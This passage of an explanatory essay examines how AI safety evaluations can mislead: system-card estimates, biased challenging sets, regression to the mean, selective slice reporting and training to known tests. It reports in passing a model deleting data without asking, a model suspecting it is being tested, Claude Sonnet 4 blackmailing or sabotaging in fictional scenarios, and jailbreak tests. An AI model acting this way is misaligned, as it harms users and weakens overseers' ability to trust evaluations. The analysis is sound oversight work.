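The worst forecast was for the browser-as-calculator behaviour first seen in GPT-5.1. The simulation-based forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as how the model's tools behaved. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A developer can reduce this kind of error with better engineering, but until it does, a low forecast for a behaviour that depends on tools is only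 weak evidence that the behaviour will be rare in the real product.

### What the newer system cards report

OpenAI first published such estimates in the GPT-5.4 card, as a pilot, and used them mainly to check that nothing had become much worse. It estimated that 99.9534% of responses wouldn't violate the harassment policy, which is 46.6 violations per 100,000 responses. The equivalent figure is 56 in the GPT-5.5 card. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it is 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three models released together.

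OpenAI had changed its simulation so much that it considered the GPT-5.5 card's estimates impossible to validate fairly. It therefore simulated the models from the last two cards with the new method and, on average, predicted about the same rate of disallowed content for both. Someone who instead compared the figures in the two cards might conclude that harassment had fallen by 85%.

That comparison showed two statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and unsafe mental health responses fell by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI accepted a 10% risk of a false alarm in each category and didn't correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance. The rise in sexual content didn't show up on the challenging set, where GPT-5.5 scored 0.944 on the sexual content prompts and GPT-5.6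 Sol scored 0.948.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) continues to report Production Benchmarks. Its section on model safety doesn't include an estimate of disallowed content in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and neither does the equivalent section that OpenAI added later that month for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI still uses deployment simulation for these models, but on its own employees' work with Codex, its coding agent, instead of ordinary ChatGPT traffic.

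In that simulation, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continued the same 54,218 tasks. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, but the gap in flagged continuations remained when OpenAI excluded those tasks. OpenAI cautions that employees' coding work isn't a direct guide to how the model behaves for outside users. The simulation also can't replace the harassment estimates, because it measures different failures in a different kind of conversation.

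### Small test sets and wrong grades

The GPT-5.5 card describes the model as performing on par with GPT-5.4 and says that the declines in score aren't statistically significant for most categories, but it doesn't name the exceptions. The GPT-5 card, by contrast, identified two significant declines for the main chat model, in threatening hate and sexual exploitation. It reported that OpenAI's researchers had reviewed the sexual exploitation violations by hand and judged them to be of low severity.

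A decline that isn't significant may still be real, especially if the test is small. The cards don't give the number of cases in each category, but the extremism scores of 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981 match four, two and one failures out of 53. If the set does contain 53 cases, GPT-5.5 failed four and GPT-5.4 failed none. Two equally safe models would produce a split that uneven about 12% of the time, which is too often to conclude that GPT-5.5 was worse, but the result is hardly evidence that the two were equal.

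Similarly, all seven scores for gore in the GPT-5.6 card match whole numbers of failures out of 65. If the test had 65 cases, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19 and GPT-5.5 failed 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models failed 26 and 27, and chance is a less likely explanation for their difference from GPT-5.5. OpenAI says the new models performed similarly to earlier ones except on gore.

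Grading errors can matter as much as sample size. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated and found that the score reflected requests to translate text containing disallowed content. These requests don't break its policies, so the published score counts some acceptable responses as failures.

Three months later, the GPT-5.6 card listed GPT-5.5's hate score as 1.000. OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment tests in the meantime, yet the scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were identical to those in the previous card. OpenAI apparently retested GPT-5.5 on the new version but reused the older models' scores from the old version. If so, the row doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 was any better than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5's self-harm score also changed between the two cards, from 0.959 to 0.917, which is larger than many of the differences between models.

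Grading errors are more common in a test built from past failures. Suppose a model breaks the standard in one response out of 1,000, and an automated grader catches all of these but also wrongly flags one safe response in 1,000. If the developer builds a new test from the flagged conversations without checking them, the model will have handled about half of them properly. The same grader would also roughly double the failure rate estimated from a representative sample, from 0.1% to 0.2%. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5.6 card that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours.

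### Comparing models on one model's failures

A test built on one model's failures gives other models an advantage, even with perfect grading and thousands of cases. Suppose models A and B each respond to the same 10,000 representative prompts, and each fails on 500 (5%), with 100 failures in common.

| | B fails | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A fails** | 100 | 400 |
| **A passes** | 400 | 9,100 |

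An evaluator who builds a challenging set from A's failures keeps only the prompts in the first row. If both models respond as they did before, A fails all 500 prompts and B fails 100, so their failure rates are 100% and 20%. The two models are equally safe, but the test leaves out the 400 prompts on which only B fails. A set built from B's failures would give the opposite result.

The bias can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model D fails on 1,000 of the prompts, twice as many as A, and 200 of these are among A's 500 failures. D fails on only 40% of the set built from A's failures, so it appears much safer than A.

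The effect is largest when models fail on different prompts. If B failed on exactly the same prompts as A, they would score the same on the set. A new model that resembles its predecessor will therefore tend to score worse than an equally safe model trained differently, because it shares more of the weaknesses the test was designed to catch.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests show how strong this kind of selection can be. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. For the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI used attacking models to write jailbreaks aimed at earlier GPT models, then tested both old and new models on the same prompts. On high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.5 refused unsafe help 11.5% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% and Astra 97.3%. On cybersecurity prompts, the figures were 57.0%, 59.0% and 91.5%.

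OpenAI notes that the earlier models' low scores are expected because the prompts were designed to defeat them. It attributes Astra's high scores to better training against such attacks. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of that training. Those prompts were still aimed at Astra's predecessors, so they don't remove the bias against the earlier models. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that adjust their approach to each model over several turns. This comparison is fairer because every model faces attacks adapted to its own weaknesses.

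The same bias can affect tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI collects conversations in which users of its earlier models reported an error, and checks whether a new model repeats that error. Astra was significantly less likely to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol. If some of the reports came from Sol's users, Sol was at a disadvantage because the test included errors it was already known to make.

It is harder to say how much selection has affected Production Benchmarks, because OpenAI describes the models whose failures it used only as its "existing models". ChatGPT agent's lead over o3 in all 11 categories could reflect real progress, the selection of cases that o3 or a similar model had failed, or both. The tie on the standard test doesn't show which explanation is right, because both models scored close to the maximum.

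### Regression to the mean

The comparison of A and B assumed that a model always gives the same response to a prompt. In practice, responses vary, so a model that fails a prompt once may pass it the next time. A set built from observed failures therefore includes both prompts the model tends to fail and prompts it failed by chance.

Suppose a model always fails on 100 of 10,000 prompts, fails one time in ten on another 4,000, and never fails on the rest. In a single run, it will produce about 500 failures, 100 from the first group and 400 from the second. If an evaluator builds a new test from those 500 prompts and runs the same model on it, the model will fail on all 100 prompts from the first group and about 40 from the second. Its failure rate on these prompts will drop from 100% to about 28%, although the model has not changed.

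More generally, if *p* is the model's probability of failing on a prompt, the expected failure rate in the second run is

E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

E is the average over all the original prompts. The second run's failure rate would be 5% if the model had the same 5% chance of failing on every prompt, and would stay at 100% if its responses never varied.

This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. It can make a useless fix look effective. A developer who collected the 500 failures, made a change to the model that had no effect, and tested it on them again would see 72% of the failures disappear. Slices found by a search tend to look less weak on fresh cases for the same reason.

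To avoid this mistake, the developer can rerun the old model alongside the new one and compare the two new results. In this example, if the fix did nothing, both versions would fail on about 28% of the set. But rerunning the old model doesn't remove the bias against it, because the set still contains prompts that are unusually difficult for that model. An equally safe model whose difficult prompts were unrelated to the old model's would fail on only about 5% of the set.

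### Pooling failures from several models

An evaluator can reduce the bias by building the test from several models' failures. If models A and B each fail on 500 prompts, and 100 of those prompts are the same, the combined set has 900 prompts. Each model fails on 500 of them, or 56%, so the two correctly score as equally safe.

The way an evaluator combines failures from different models affects how the models compare. Model D fails twice as often as A, and together they fail on 1,300 different prompts. If the evaluator keeps all of these prompts, D fails on 77% and A on 38%, which preserves the two-to-one ratio. If the evaluator takes 250 failures from each model, the failure rates are about 70% for D and 60% for A. Taking equal numbers hides most of the difference because it ignores that A's failures took longer to find.

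Pooling failures is also fair only to the models whose failures were pooled. Suppose a new model, C, fails on 500 of the original prompts, 100 of which it shares with A alone and 100 with B alone. On the combined set of 900, C fails 22% of the time while A and B each fail 56% of the time, although all three fail equally often on the original prompts. System cards usually have this problem because the developer assembles the test before the new model exists. To treat C fairly, the evaluator would have to run it on the original 10,000 prompts and add the 300 that only C fails to the combined set.

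A representative comparison with model C requires keeping the original prompts, including the thousands that every model passed, and grading C's responses to all of them. An evaluator who can do this needs the pooled set of failures mainly to study them in detail or to retest them without rerunning every prompt.

An option that takes less work is to choose cases without looking at how any of the compared models responded. For example, the evaluator could oversample conversations about self-harm in a rarely supported language by drawing extra cases at random from that slice. The slice may still be harder for one model than for another, but that is a real difference between the models within the slice. The comparison then depends on which slices the evaluator chose, rather than on which model's failures supplied the cases.

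## How a developer's choice of slices can change the result

A developer that tests its own model can improve the published result without changing the model or falsifying a grade. Suppose the imaginary assistant passes its safety evaluation if no reported slice has a failure rate above 10%. The failure rate is 0.1% for ordinary requests (slice A), 2% for medical advice (slice B), and 20% for self-harm conversations in a rarely supported language (slice C), so the assistant should fail.

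The table lists seven choices that make the result look better, and the trace each one leaves for someone judging the report.

| Choice | Published result | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: C is never listed | A and B pass | Traffic shares, if given, add up to 99% |
| Merging: B and C become one slice | The merged slice passes at 5% | A broad category with no results for its parts |
| Substitution: B gets most of the cases | B passes at 2% | No stated reason for concentrating on B |
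| Thin testing: ten cases from C | C passes 38% of the time | A small case count or a wide margin of error |
| Repeated draws: the best of five sets of ten | C passes about 90% of the time | Usually none, except in the developer's own records |
| Traffic weights: C counts for 0.1% of use, not 1% | Overall rate of 0.215%, not 0.394% | The source and date of the usage data |
| Retirement: C disappears after a bad result | Every remaining slice passes | A category missing since the previous report |

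### How the choices work

If the developer omits slice C, the combined failure rate of the other two is 0.196%, half the true overall rate. When a report doesn't give traffic shares, a reader can look for gaps by comparing its categories with those in an earlier report, another developer's list or the languages the product supports. But a list can include every topic and still omit a slice defined in some other way. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's November 2026 warning that a model may handle a user's first message well and respond inappropriately by the fifth. A test made up of single messages misses such failures, whatever topics it covers.

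Merging slices B and C keeps C's cases in the test but removes C's separate result from the report. Together the two slices make up 6% of traffic, and their combined failure rate is (5 × 2% + 1 × 20%) / 6 = 5%. A merged category called "sensitive conversations" would therefore pass, as long as B had at least 1.25 times as much traffic as C.

The result also depends on the mix of cases inside the category. The 5% figure assumes that five of every six cases come from B, as they do in real use. If the developer drew 300 cases from each slice and counted the failures without reweighting them, the category's measured failure rate would be 11%.

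A reader can calculate how high a failure rate a merged category might hide. If the category's failure rate is *r*, a slice that makes up a fraction *s* of it could have a failure rate as high as *r*/*s*. Slice C is a sixth of the merged category, so if the category's failure rate is 5%, C's could be as high as 30%.

Substitution means oversampling a slice that sounds dangerous but isn't where the model is weak. Suppose the developer takes 400 cases from A and 600 from B, the medical advice slice. B then gets 12 times its share of traffic, and the test's raw failure rate is about 1.2%, three times the assistant's true rate, so the test looks demanding. Every published number is correct, and the test measures B well, with a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, but it provides no information about C. The reader's best clue is whether the developer explains why B needed 600 cases, for example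 by describing a search that found B to be weak.

With thin testing, a weak slice can pass by chance. The probability that ten random cases from C contain at most one failure is 0.8¹⁰ + 10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or 38%. With 50 cases, C would have a 5% chance of passing, and with 100 cases about 0.6%. This can happen without the developer planning it, because a representative test of 1,000 cases includes only ten from C. Readers can see the problem from the case count, since one failure in ten gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 45%, which is too wide to conclude that C meets the limit.

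Drawing several samples makes a lucky result likely. If the developer draws five separate samples of ten cases and publishes the best, the chance that C passes is 1 − 0.62⁵, or about 90%. If the developer pooled the same 50 cases, C would have a 5% chance of passing. This method depends on small samples, since the best of five samples of 100 would pass less than 3% of the time. It is also the hardest choice to detect, because the published sample looks like any other random sample. A developer might even do it without feeling that it is cheating, by rerunning a test after adjusting the grader's instructions, again after fixing a software fault, and stopping when the result looks right.

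Wrong traffic weights distort both the overall rate and the rate for any merged category. If the developer counts C as 0.1% of traffic and adds the difference to A's share, the merged category's failure rate drops from 5% to 2.4%. A weight that low could come from data collected before the product launched in a country where people speak the language.

The developer can also change what counts as traffic. Adding an equal number of automated coding requests that never fail would halve the overall failure rate to 0.197% without making anyone safer. If the report gives every slice's failure rate, a reader can recalculate the overall rate with different weights.

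Retiring a slice can make an unchanged model appear to improve. The simple average of the three slices' failure rates is 7.4%. Without C, it is 1.05%, which is 86% lower. Anyone who compares the two reports can see that C is missing, but not why. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card no longer includes ChatGPT traffic estimates, but this isn't evidence of a bad result.

Developers also retire tests for good reasons, and they can explain those reasons publicly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop using a well-known coding test because of contamination, meaning that test material had entered models' training data. It also recommended a replacement. Readers can assess that explanation, which they can't do when a developer drops a category without giving one.

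Seeing some of the underlying cases isn't enough either. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of fairness audits, found that a sample supplied by the audited company can look representative and still mislead.

### Documented selective reporting

The most detailed evidence of selective reporting in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants there before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. The leaderboard published scores only for models that became publicly available. A developer could therefore test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished, which has the same effect as drawing several samples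 and reporting only the best.

To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes only the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

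The size of the benefit is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report their simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena argues that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on it. There is good evidence that Meta tested many variants, but it doesn't establish how much this raised Meta's published score.

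New votes at least partly correct a lucky score on a leaderboard, but a safety report has no such correction. If the developer publishes one failure in ten cases for slice C, nobody adds more cases afterwards.

In a separate admission about Llama 4, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

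The same method would work on slices. Suppose one version of the assistant fails on 2% of cases in B and 20% in C, while another fails on 12% in B and 8% in C. Neither version passes on both slices, but a developer who reported B's result from the first and C's from the second would show two passes.

Detecting this requires knowing which version produced each score, and a model's public name may not identify the version. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that some names always point to a developer's latest model, so the system behind a name can change. As of April 2026, Chatbot Arena's rules require developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is the one they intend to release (Arena, 2026).

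*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how much selective reporting could change results, without accusing anyone of it. The study compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. Someone choosing which four datasets to report could make 46% of the methods each look best, and could put 77% in the top three. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, which gives that person many chances to find a set that favours a particular method. Increasing the number of datasets from three to six reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

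Choosing which datasets to report can also reverse a comparison. Across 66 datasets, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did better on average than logistic regression, a simpler method. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) shows that reporting only the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression could support the opposite conclusion. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) presents a deliberately worthless method that beat the baseline on all 20 datasets its inventors chose to report.

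These confirmed cases involve a leaderboard of user preferences, tests of ability and academic demonstrations, not safety slices. They show that selection can change results and that at least one major developer's team selected among its results, but not that any developer found a weak safety slice and hid it. Hidden selection often leaves no public trace, so the lack of a confirmed case isn't strong evidence that developers don't hide weak safety slices.

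On safety, researchers have mostly documented missing results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that almost all leading developers report results on tests of ability, while results on responsible AI benchmarks, which cover areas such as safety and fairness, remain sparse. According to AI News, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with published results on more than two of the responsible AI benchmarks in the report's table. These counts can understate how much developers test, because developers may use their own tests instead, as OpenAI does with Production Benchmarks.

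The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

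The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers of 25 out of 30 AI agents disclosed no internal safety results. Many described the safety of the underlying language model but said little or nothing about the agent built on it. This resembles substitution, since readers get results for the model instead of the agent.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence of deliberate selection in this area. The researchers scored 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources on how much detail each gave on seven topics, including bias, harmful content and privacy. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 out of 3 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of the gap is probably due to the method, because the researchers found outside evaluations by searching for these topics,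 and a source found that way is unlikely to score zero.

In their ten interviews with people at AI developers, one interviewee said that bias isn't a priority in the current political climate and is "something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental impacts to avoid looking bad. Several developers' reporting on bias also became less detailed over time. The two interviewees' statements show that reputation influences what companies report, but neither is about a specific bad result that a company withheld.

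A developer can also publish a bad result and draw attention away from it. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a decline in the handling of self-harm risks, which Anthropic disclosed beneath a reassuring headline. The analysis also reports comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. Readers can still find such a decline by going through the detailed results, which they couldn't do if the developer had omitted the slice.

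However, *Silent Updates* finds that six of nine AI providers publish safety comparisons between successive versions of their models, which makes it easier to notice when a category gets worse or disappears. It also notes that xAI used its Grok 4.1 model card to correct an error in its earlier reporting.

### Honest reasons for the same choices

A developer can omit, merge or barely test a slice without meaning to mislead anyone. Roque and colleagues define cherry-picking to include random as well as deliberate selection, because either can leave an unrepresentative set of tests. Readers can't see slice C's failure rate if the developer leaves the slice out, whether deliberately or because they never thought of it.

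Privacy concerns can skew the result without any intent to mislead. People discussing self-harm may be especially likely to use temporary chats or withhold their data, in which case OpenAI's simulations will contain too few of their conversations. A developer might also merge rare slices so that nobody can identify an individual from the results.

Category lists also go out of date. A developer that wrote its list before the assistant supported the language in slice C would omit the slice until someone revised the list. But keeping the old list lets readers compare new scores with earlier ones.

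Sometimes a slice goes unmeasured because nobody has a good way to run or grade the test. Reuel and colleagues attribute the sparse reporting on privacy partly to a lack of reliable methods. They see the decline in environmental reporting as a change in priorities, since companies had reported those figures before. Tests can also be risky. Ryan reports that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access. Any slice that depended on those tests would have gone unmeasured during that time for reasons unrelated to the scores.

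Developers may also focus their tests on failures they know how to fix. Suppose the assistant's developer has a remedy for bad medical advice, slice B, but none for slice C, so it concentrates its tests on B. The remedy cuts B's failure rate from 2% to 1%. The developer can truthfully report that the failure rate in the most heavily tested slice has halved, although the overall rate has fallen by only 13% and nothing has changed for people in C. The engineers may have focused on B only to check whether their remedy worked.

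Technical faults can also force omissions, and these are often harmless. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that developers leave out coding tasks that won't run on their systems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch AI uses 484, and calculates that leaving out the same tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on one version of the test from 59.9% to 59.8%.

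Those developers gave the number of tasks, so a reader can calculate the omission's largest possible effect. A model that solved 75% of 477 tasks would score between about 72% and 76% on all 500, depending on whether it failed or solved the other 23. The same calculation can give a much wider range for safety slices, because a slice with 1% of traffic can contain half of all failures.

The best way to tell honest omission from deliberate selection is to establish whether the developer chose the slices before or after seeing the results. A developer that dropped one of the assistant's three slices at random would drop C a third of the time, while one that had seen the results could drop it every time. But *The UCR Time Series Archive* notes that outsiders can rarely tell which happened. A plausible reason for dropping a slice doesn't settle the question, because a developer may discover the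 privacy problem only after the slice has done badly.

There is also no neutral list of slices that a developer could adopt. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies and concluded that every benchmark involves value judgements as well as technical decisions. Deciding that medical advice is one slice, or that self-harm needs a separate result for each language, is one such value judgement. The studies they reviewed also describe misaligned incentives and developers gaming their results, so it matters who makes these judgements.

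### The developer's case for choosing

Developers have a good argument for choosing the slices themselves, because they have the usage data and know the weak spots best. They may also have user complaints, results from earlier versions, and engineers who remember which problems they never solved.

An outside evaluator without that information could easily do worse. Suppose one lists 100 plausible slices and divides 1,000 cases equally among them. Even if slice C is on the list, it gets only ten cases and passes 38% of the time. The evaluator, though honest, would have tested C too thinly, whereas a developer acting in good faith could have assigned it 300 cases from the start.

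Kumari explains in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house evaluations let companies find weaknesses during training and change their safeguards before release. Similarly, LMArena says private testing on its leaderboard helps developers identify their best models. If developers had to publish every early test, they might run fewer of them and not discover some weak slices until after release.

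Developers sometimes choose tests that make their models look worse, as OpenAI did when it introduced Production Benchmarks. A developer trying only to look safe could have kept the older, saturated test. Choosing a less flattering test is better evidence of good faith than a high score on a slice the developer selected without explanation, but it doesn't show that the new test covers every serious weakness.

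A developer that knows enough to test slice C properly also knows enough to avoid it. One of the people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that evaluations often run only if they support product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. An evaluation of a slice with 1% of traffic may meet none of these conditions. The argument therefore supports using the developer's data and expertise to propose slices, but it doesn't require that the developer alone decide which results the public sees. An outside evaluator could add slices to the developer's list without removing any.

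## What happens when the developer knows the slices in advance

A safety test can mislead even if an honest outside evaluator chooses the slices and publishes every result. A developer that knows the choice before it finishes training has a reason to work on those slices and neglect the others. Suppose an evaluator announces that it will test the imaginary assistant on medical advice (slice B) but not on self-harm conversations in a rarely supported language (slice C). The developer has time to halve the failure rate in only one of the two. Working on C would prevent twice as many failures, but only working on B would improve the published score.

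### Leaked cases, trained slices and real repairs

Leaked test cases are a separate problem. A model trained on the exact prompts may score well from memory, and an evaluator can detect this by writing new prompts on the same topic. New prompts wouldn't reveal that a developer had trained for slice B, because the model really has improved there. The published result for B is correct, but it no longer indicates how the model does elsewhere.

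Published prompts can also make a model look worse. The Aithos Foundation's *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* describes tests of a well-known insider trading scenario and 200 reworded versions of it. Llama 3 broke the rules in more than 85% of runs with the original prompt and in 1% with much shorter versions. Versions about as long as the original also raised the failure rate, and the cause is unknown, so this isn't firm evidence of a leak. The results do show that a single prompt can be a poor measure of a slice.

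Preparing for a known type of test can raise scores substantially even if no test questions leak. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 language models, all now old. Given the same amount of computing power, models trained after November 2023 beat earlier ones by 7 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and by 19 points on school mathematics. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on each type of question, and both gaps shrank to about half a point, which suggests that preparation had accounted for most of the newer models' lead. They don't consider such preparation malpractice.

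The public should sometimes want developers to prepare for the test. If a developer learns about slice C, trains on similar conversations and cuts the failure rate on fresh cases from 20% to 2%, people whose conversations fall in C are safer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers direct training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a specific jailbreak. Direct training is riskier when the tested slice represents a wider weakness.

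Anthropic's own experiments illustrate the risk. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of fictional scenarios in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1%. Yet training on similar scenarios didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. An evaluator who relied on the original scenarios would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

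Evidence on how much developers train for known tests is mixed, and it mostly concerns ability rather than safety. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of benchmarks it had fixed in advance, including two that weren't public. The model performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it matched models released only two months earlier. It scored 74% to GPT-5.5's 81% on a public coding test, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private one. Training for known tests could explain these gaps, but so could selective reporting, or a private test that requires different skills. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated abilities on benchmarks developers were thought to optimise for with those on other benchmarks,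 and found no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting.

### A game between an evaluator and a developer

In *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, Truong, Wang and colleagues analyse the problem as a game. A task in the game can be anything from a single prompt to a whole benchmark. The game is easy to apply to safety testing if we treat each task as a slice and performance on the task as the model's pass rate in that slice, but this mapping is not from the paper.

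In this version, each of the *F* slices has a social relevance, μ, a weight for how much it matters. The weights add up to 1 and could be traffic shares, for example. The evaluator wants to maximize the average pass rate across all *F* slices, weighted by relevance, while the developer wants to maximize the published score.

The evaluator knows some slices and has test cases for only part of those. The developer knows others, perhaps from its usage data, and some are unknown to both. The developer doesn't know exactly which slices the evaluator has.

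The game has three moves:

1. The evaluator publishes the scoring rule and the method for choosing slices, which may include a random draw.
2. The developer sees both and decides which model to build.
3. The evaluator makes any random draw, tests the model and publishes the score.

Truong and colleagues first prove that no fixed, published set of slices can guarantee that the developer builds the best model for society. For any model that doesn't get the top score on the published set, there could be another slice, outside the set, where that model does much better and which matters enough to make it the best model overall. The developer would still build the model with the top score, because the extra slice doesn't affect the score. A fixed set can still work in some cases. For example, if the work on slice B also happened to fix slice C, publishing B alone would do no harm.

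If the evaluator picks which slice to test at random, that changes what the developer should do. Suppose four slices matter equally, and the model passes 80% of cases in each. The developer has enough resources to raise one slice to 100%, two to 95%, or all four to 90%. The table shows the developer's expected score when the evaluator tests one slice.

| Training plan | Evaluator announces slice 1 | Developer expects a draw from slices 1 and 2 | Developer expects a draw from all four |
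|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Slices 1 and 2 | 95% | 95% | 87.5% |
| All four slices | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The developer's best plan is the first plan in the first case, the second in the second case and the third in the third case. The developer chooses based on which slices it thinks might be tested, not which ones the evaluator has. An evaluator with test cases for only slices 1 and 2 can therefore get the developer to improve all four slices by not revealing which two it has.

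### How much a random draw can lose

The developer's expectations may not match what matters to society. Truong and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss when the evaluator draws one slice at random:

loss ≤ 4*B* × TV(μ, π̃)

The loss is the difference in relevance-weighted pass rate between the best model the developer could have built and the one it did build. *B* is the largest possible difference in pass rate on any one slice between two models the developer could build. π̃ is the relative chance the developer gives each slice of coming up. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't overlap.

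Suppose three slices have relevance weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the developer expects them to come up 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The distance is half of (0.1 + 0 + 0.1), which is 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.4*B*. If no slice's pass rate could vary by more than 20 percentage points, the developer's model would be at most 8 points worse on average than the best one.

The proof compares the developer's estimate of each model's value with its true value. Wrong expectations can make the estimate for any model wrong by at most 2*B* × TV. The developer might overrate the model it builds by that much and underrate the best model by the same amount, so the loss is at most 4*B* × TV. Since the loss can never exceed *B*, this limit is useful only when the TV distance is below a quarter.

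### What repeated tests reveal

A score based on one random slice is too noisy for most purposes. If the pass rate on a single slice is typically about 10 percentage points away from the average across slices, averaging 25 slices drawn at random from a large pool reduces the typical error to about 2 points, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number drawn. But if the evaluator publishes the drawn slices after each round, the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test.

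Truong and colleagues calculate how much this learning can cost. They assume that the developer knows all *F* slices and starts with expectations that match social relevance exactly. After the evaluator has revealed *m* slices, counting repeats, the limit is

loss ≤ 4*Bm* / (*m* + *F*)

If 900 slices exist and 100 have been revealed, the loss is at most 4*B* × 100/1,000, or 0.4*B*, though it could be smaller. An evaluator who tested ten slices a week would reveal 100 slices in ten weeks and 300 in 30 weeks, when the limit on the loss would equal *B*. The limit is uninformative once *m* passes a third of *F*.

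The formula also depends on how firmly the developer holds its initial expectations. In the proof, these expectations carry as much weight as *F* observations, so it takes hundreds of revealed slices to shift them. If they carried the weight of only 90 observations, the limit would become uninformative after 30 revealed slices instead of 300.

Evaluators can also reveal slices without publishing them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, points out that testing a commercial model usually means sending every prompt to the developer's servers, where the developer could record it. Some developers also receive more test data than others. Singh and colleagues estimated that two companies had each received about a fifth of the data from Chatbot Arena.

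### Adding slices faster than the developer learns

The evaluator can counter the leak by finding neglected slices and adding them to the test. In the repeated game, the evaluator discovers one gap each round and is more likely to find a large gap than a small one. It then shifts a fraction ρ of the test's weight to the missing slice and others like it. Leaving out the constant 4*B*, the limit on the expected loss after *t* rounds is the smaller of two quantities:

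*m* / (*m* + *F*)  and  (1 − ρ)ᵗ √(*D*₀/2) + ε

The first is the amount the developer could have learned, and the second measures how biased the test still is. *D*₀ is the initial mismatch between the test's mix of slices and social relevance, and ε is the error that remains because each correction is imprecise. If ρ is 0.1, only about 12% of the initial bias remains after 20 rounds, apart from ε.

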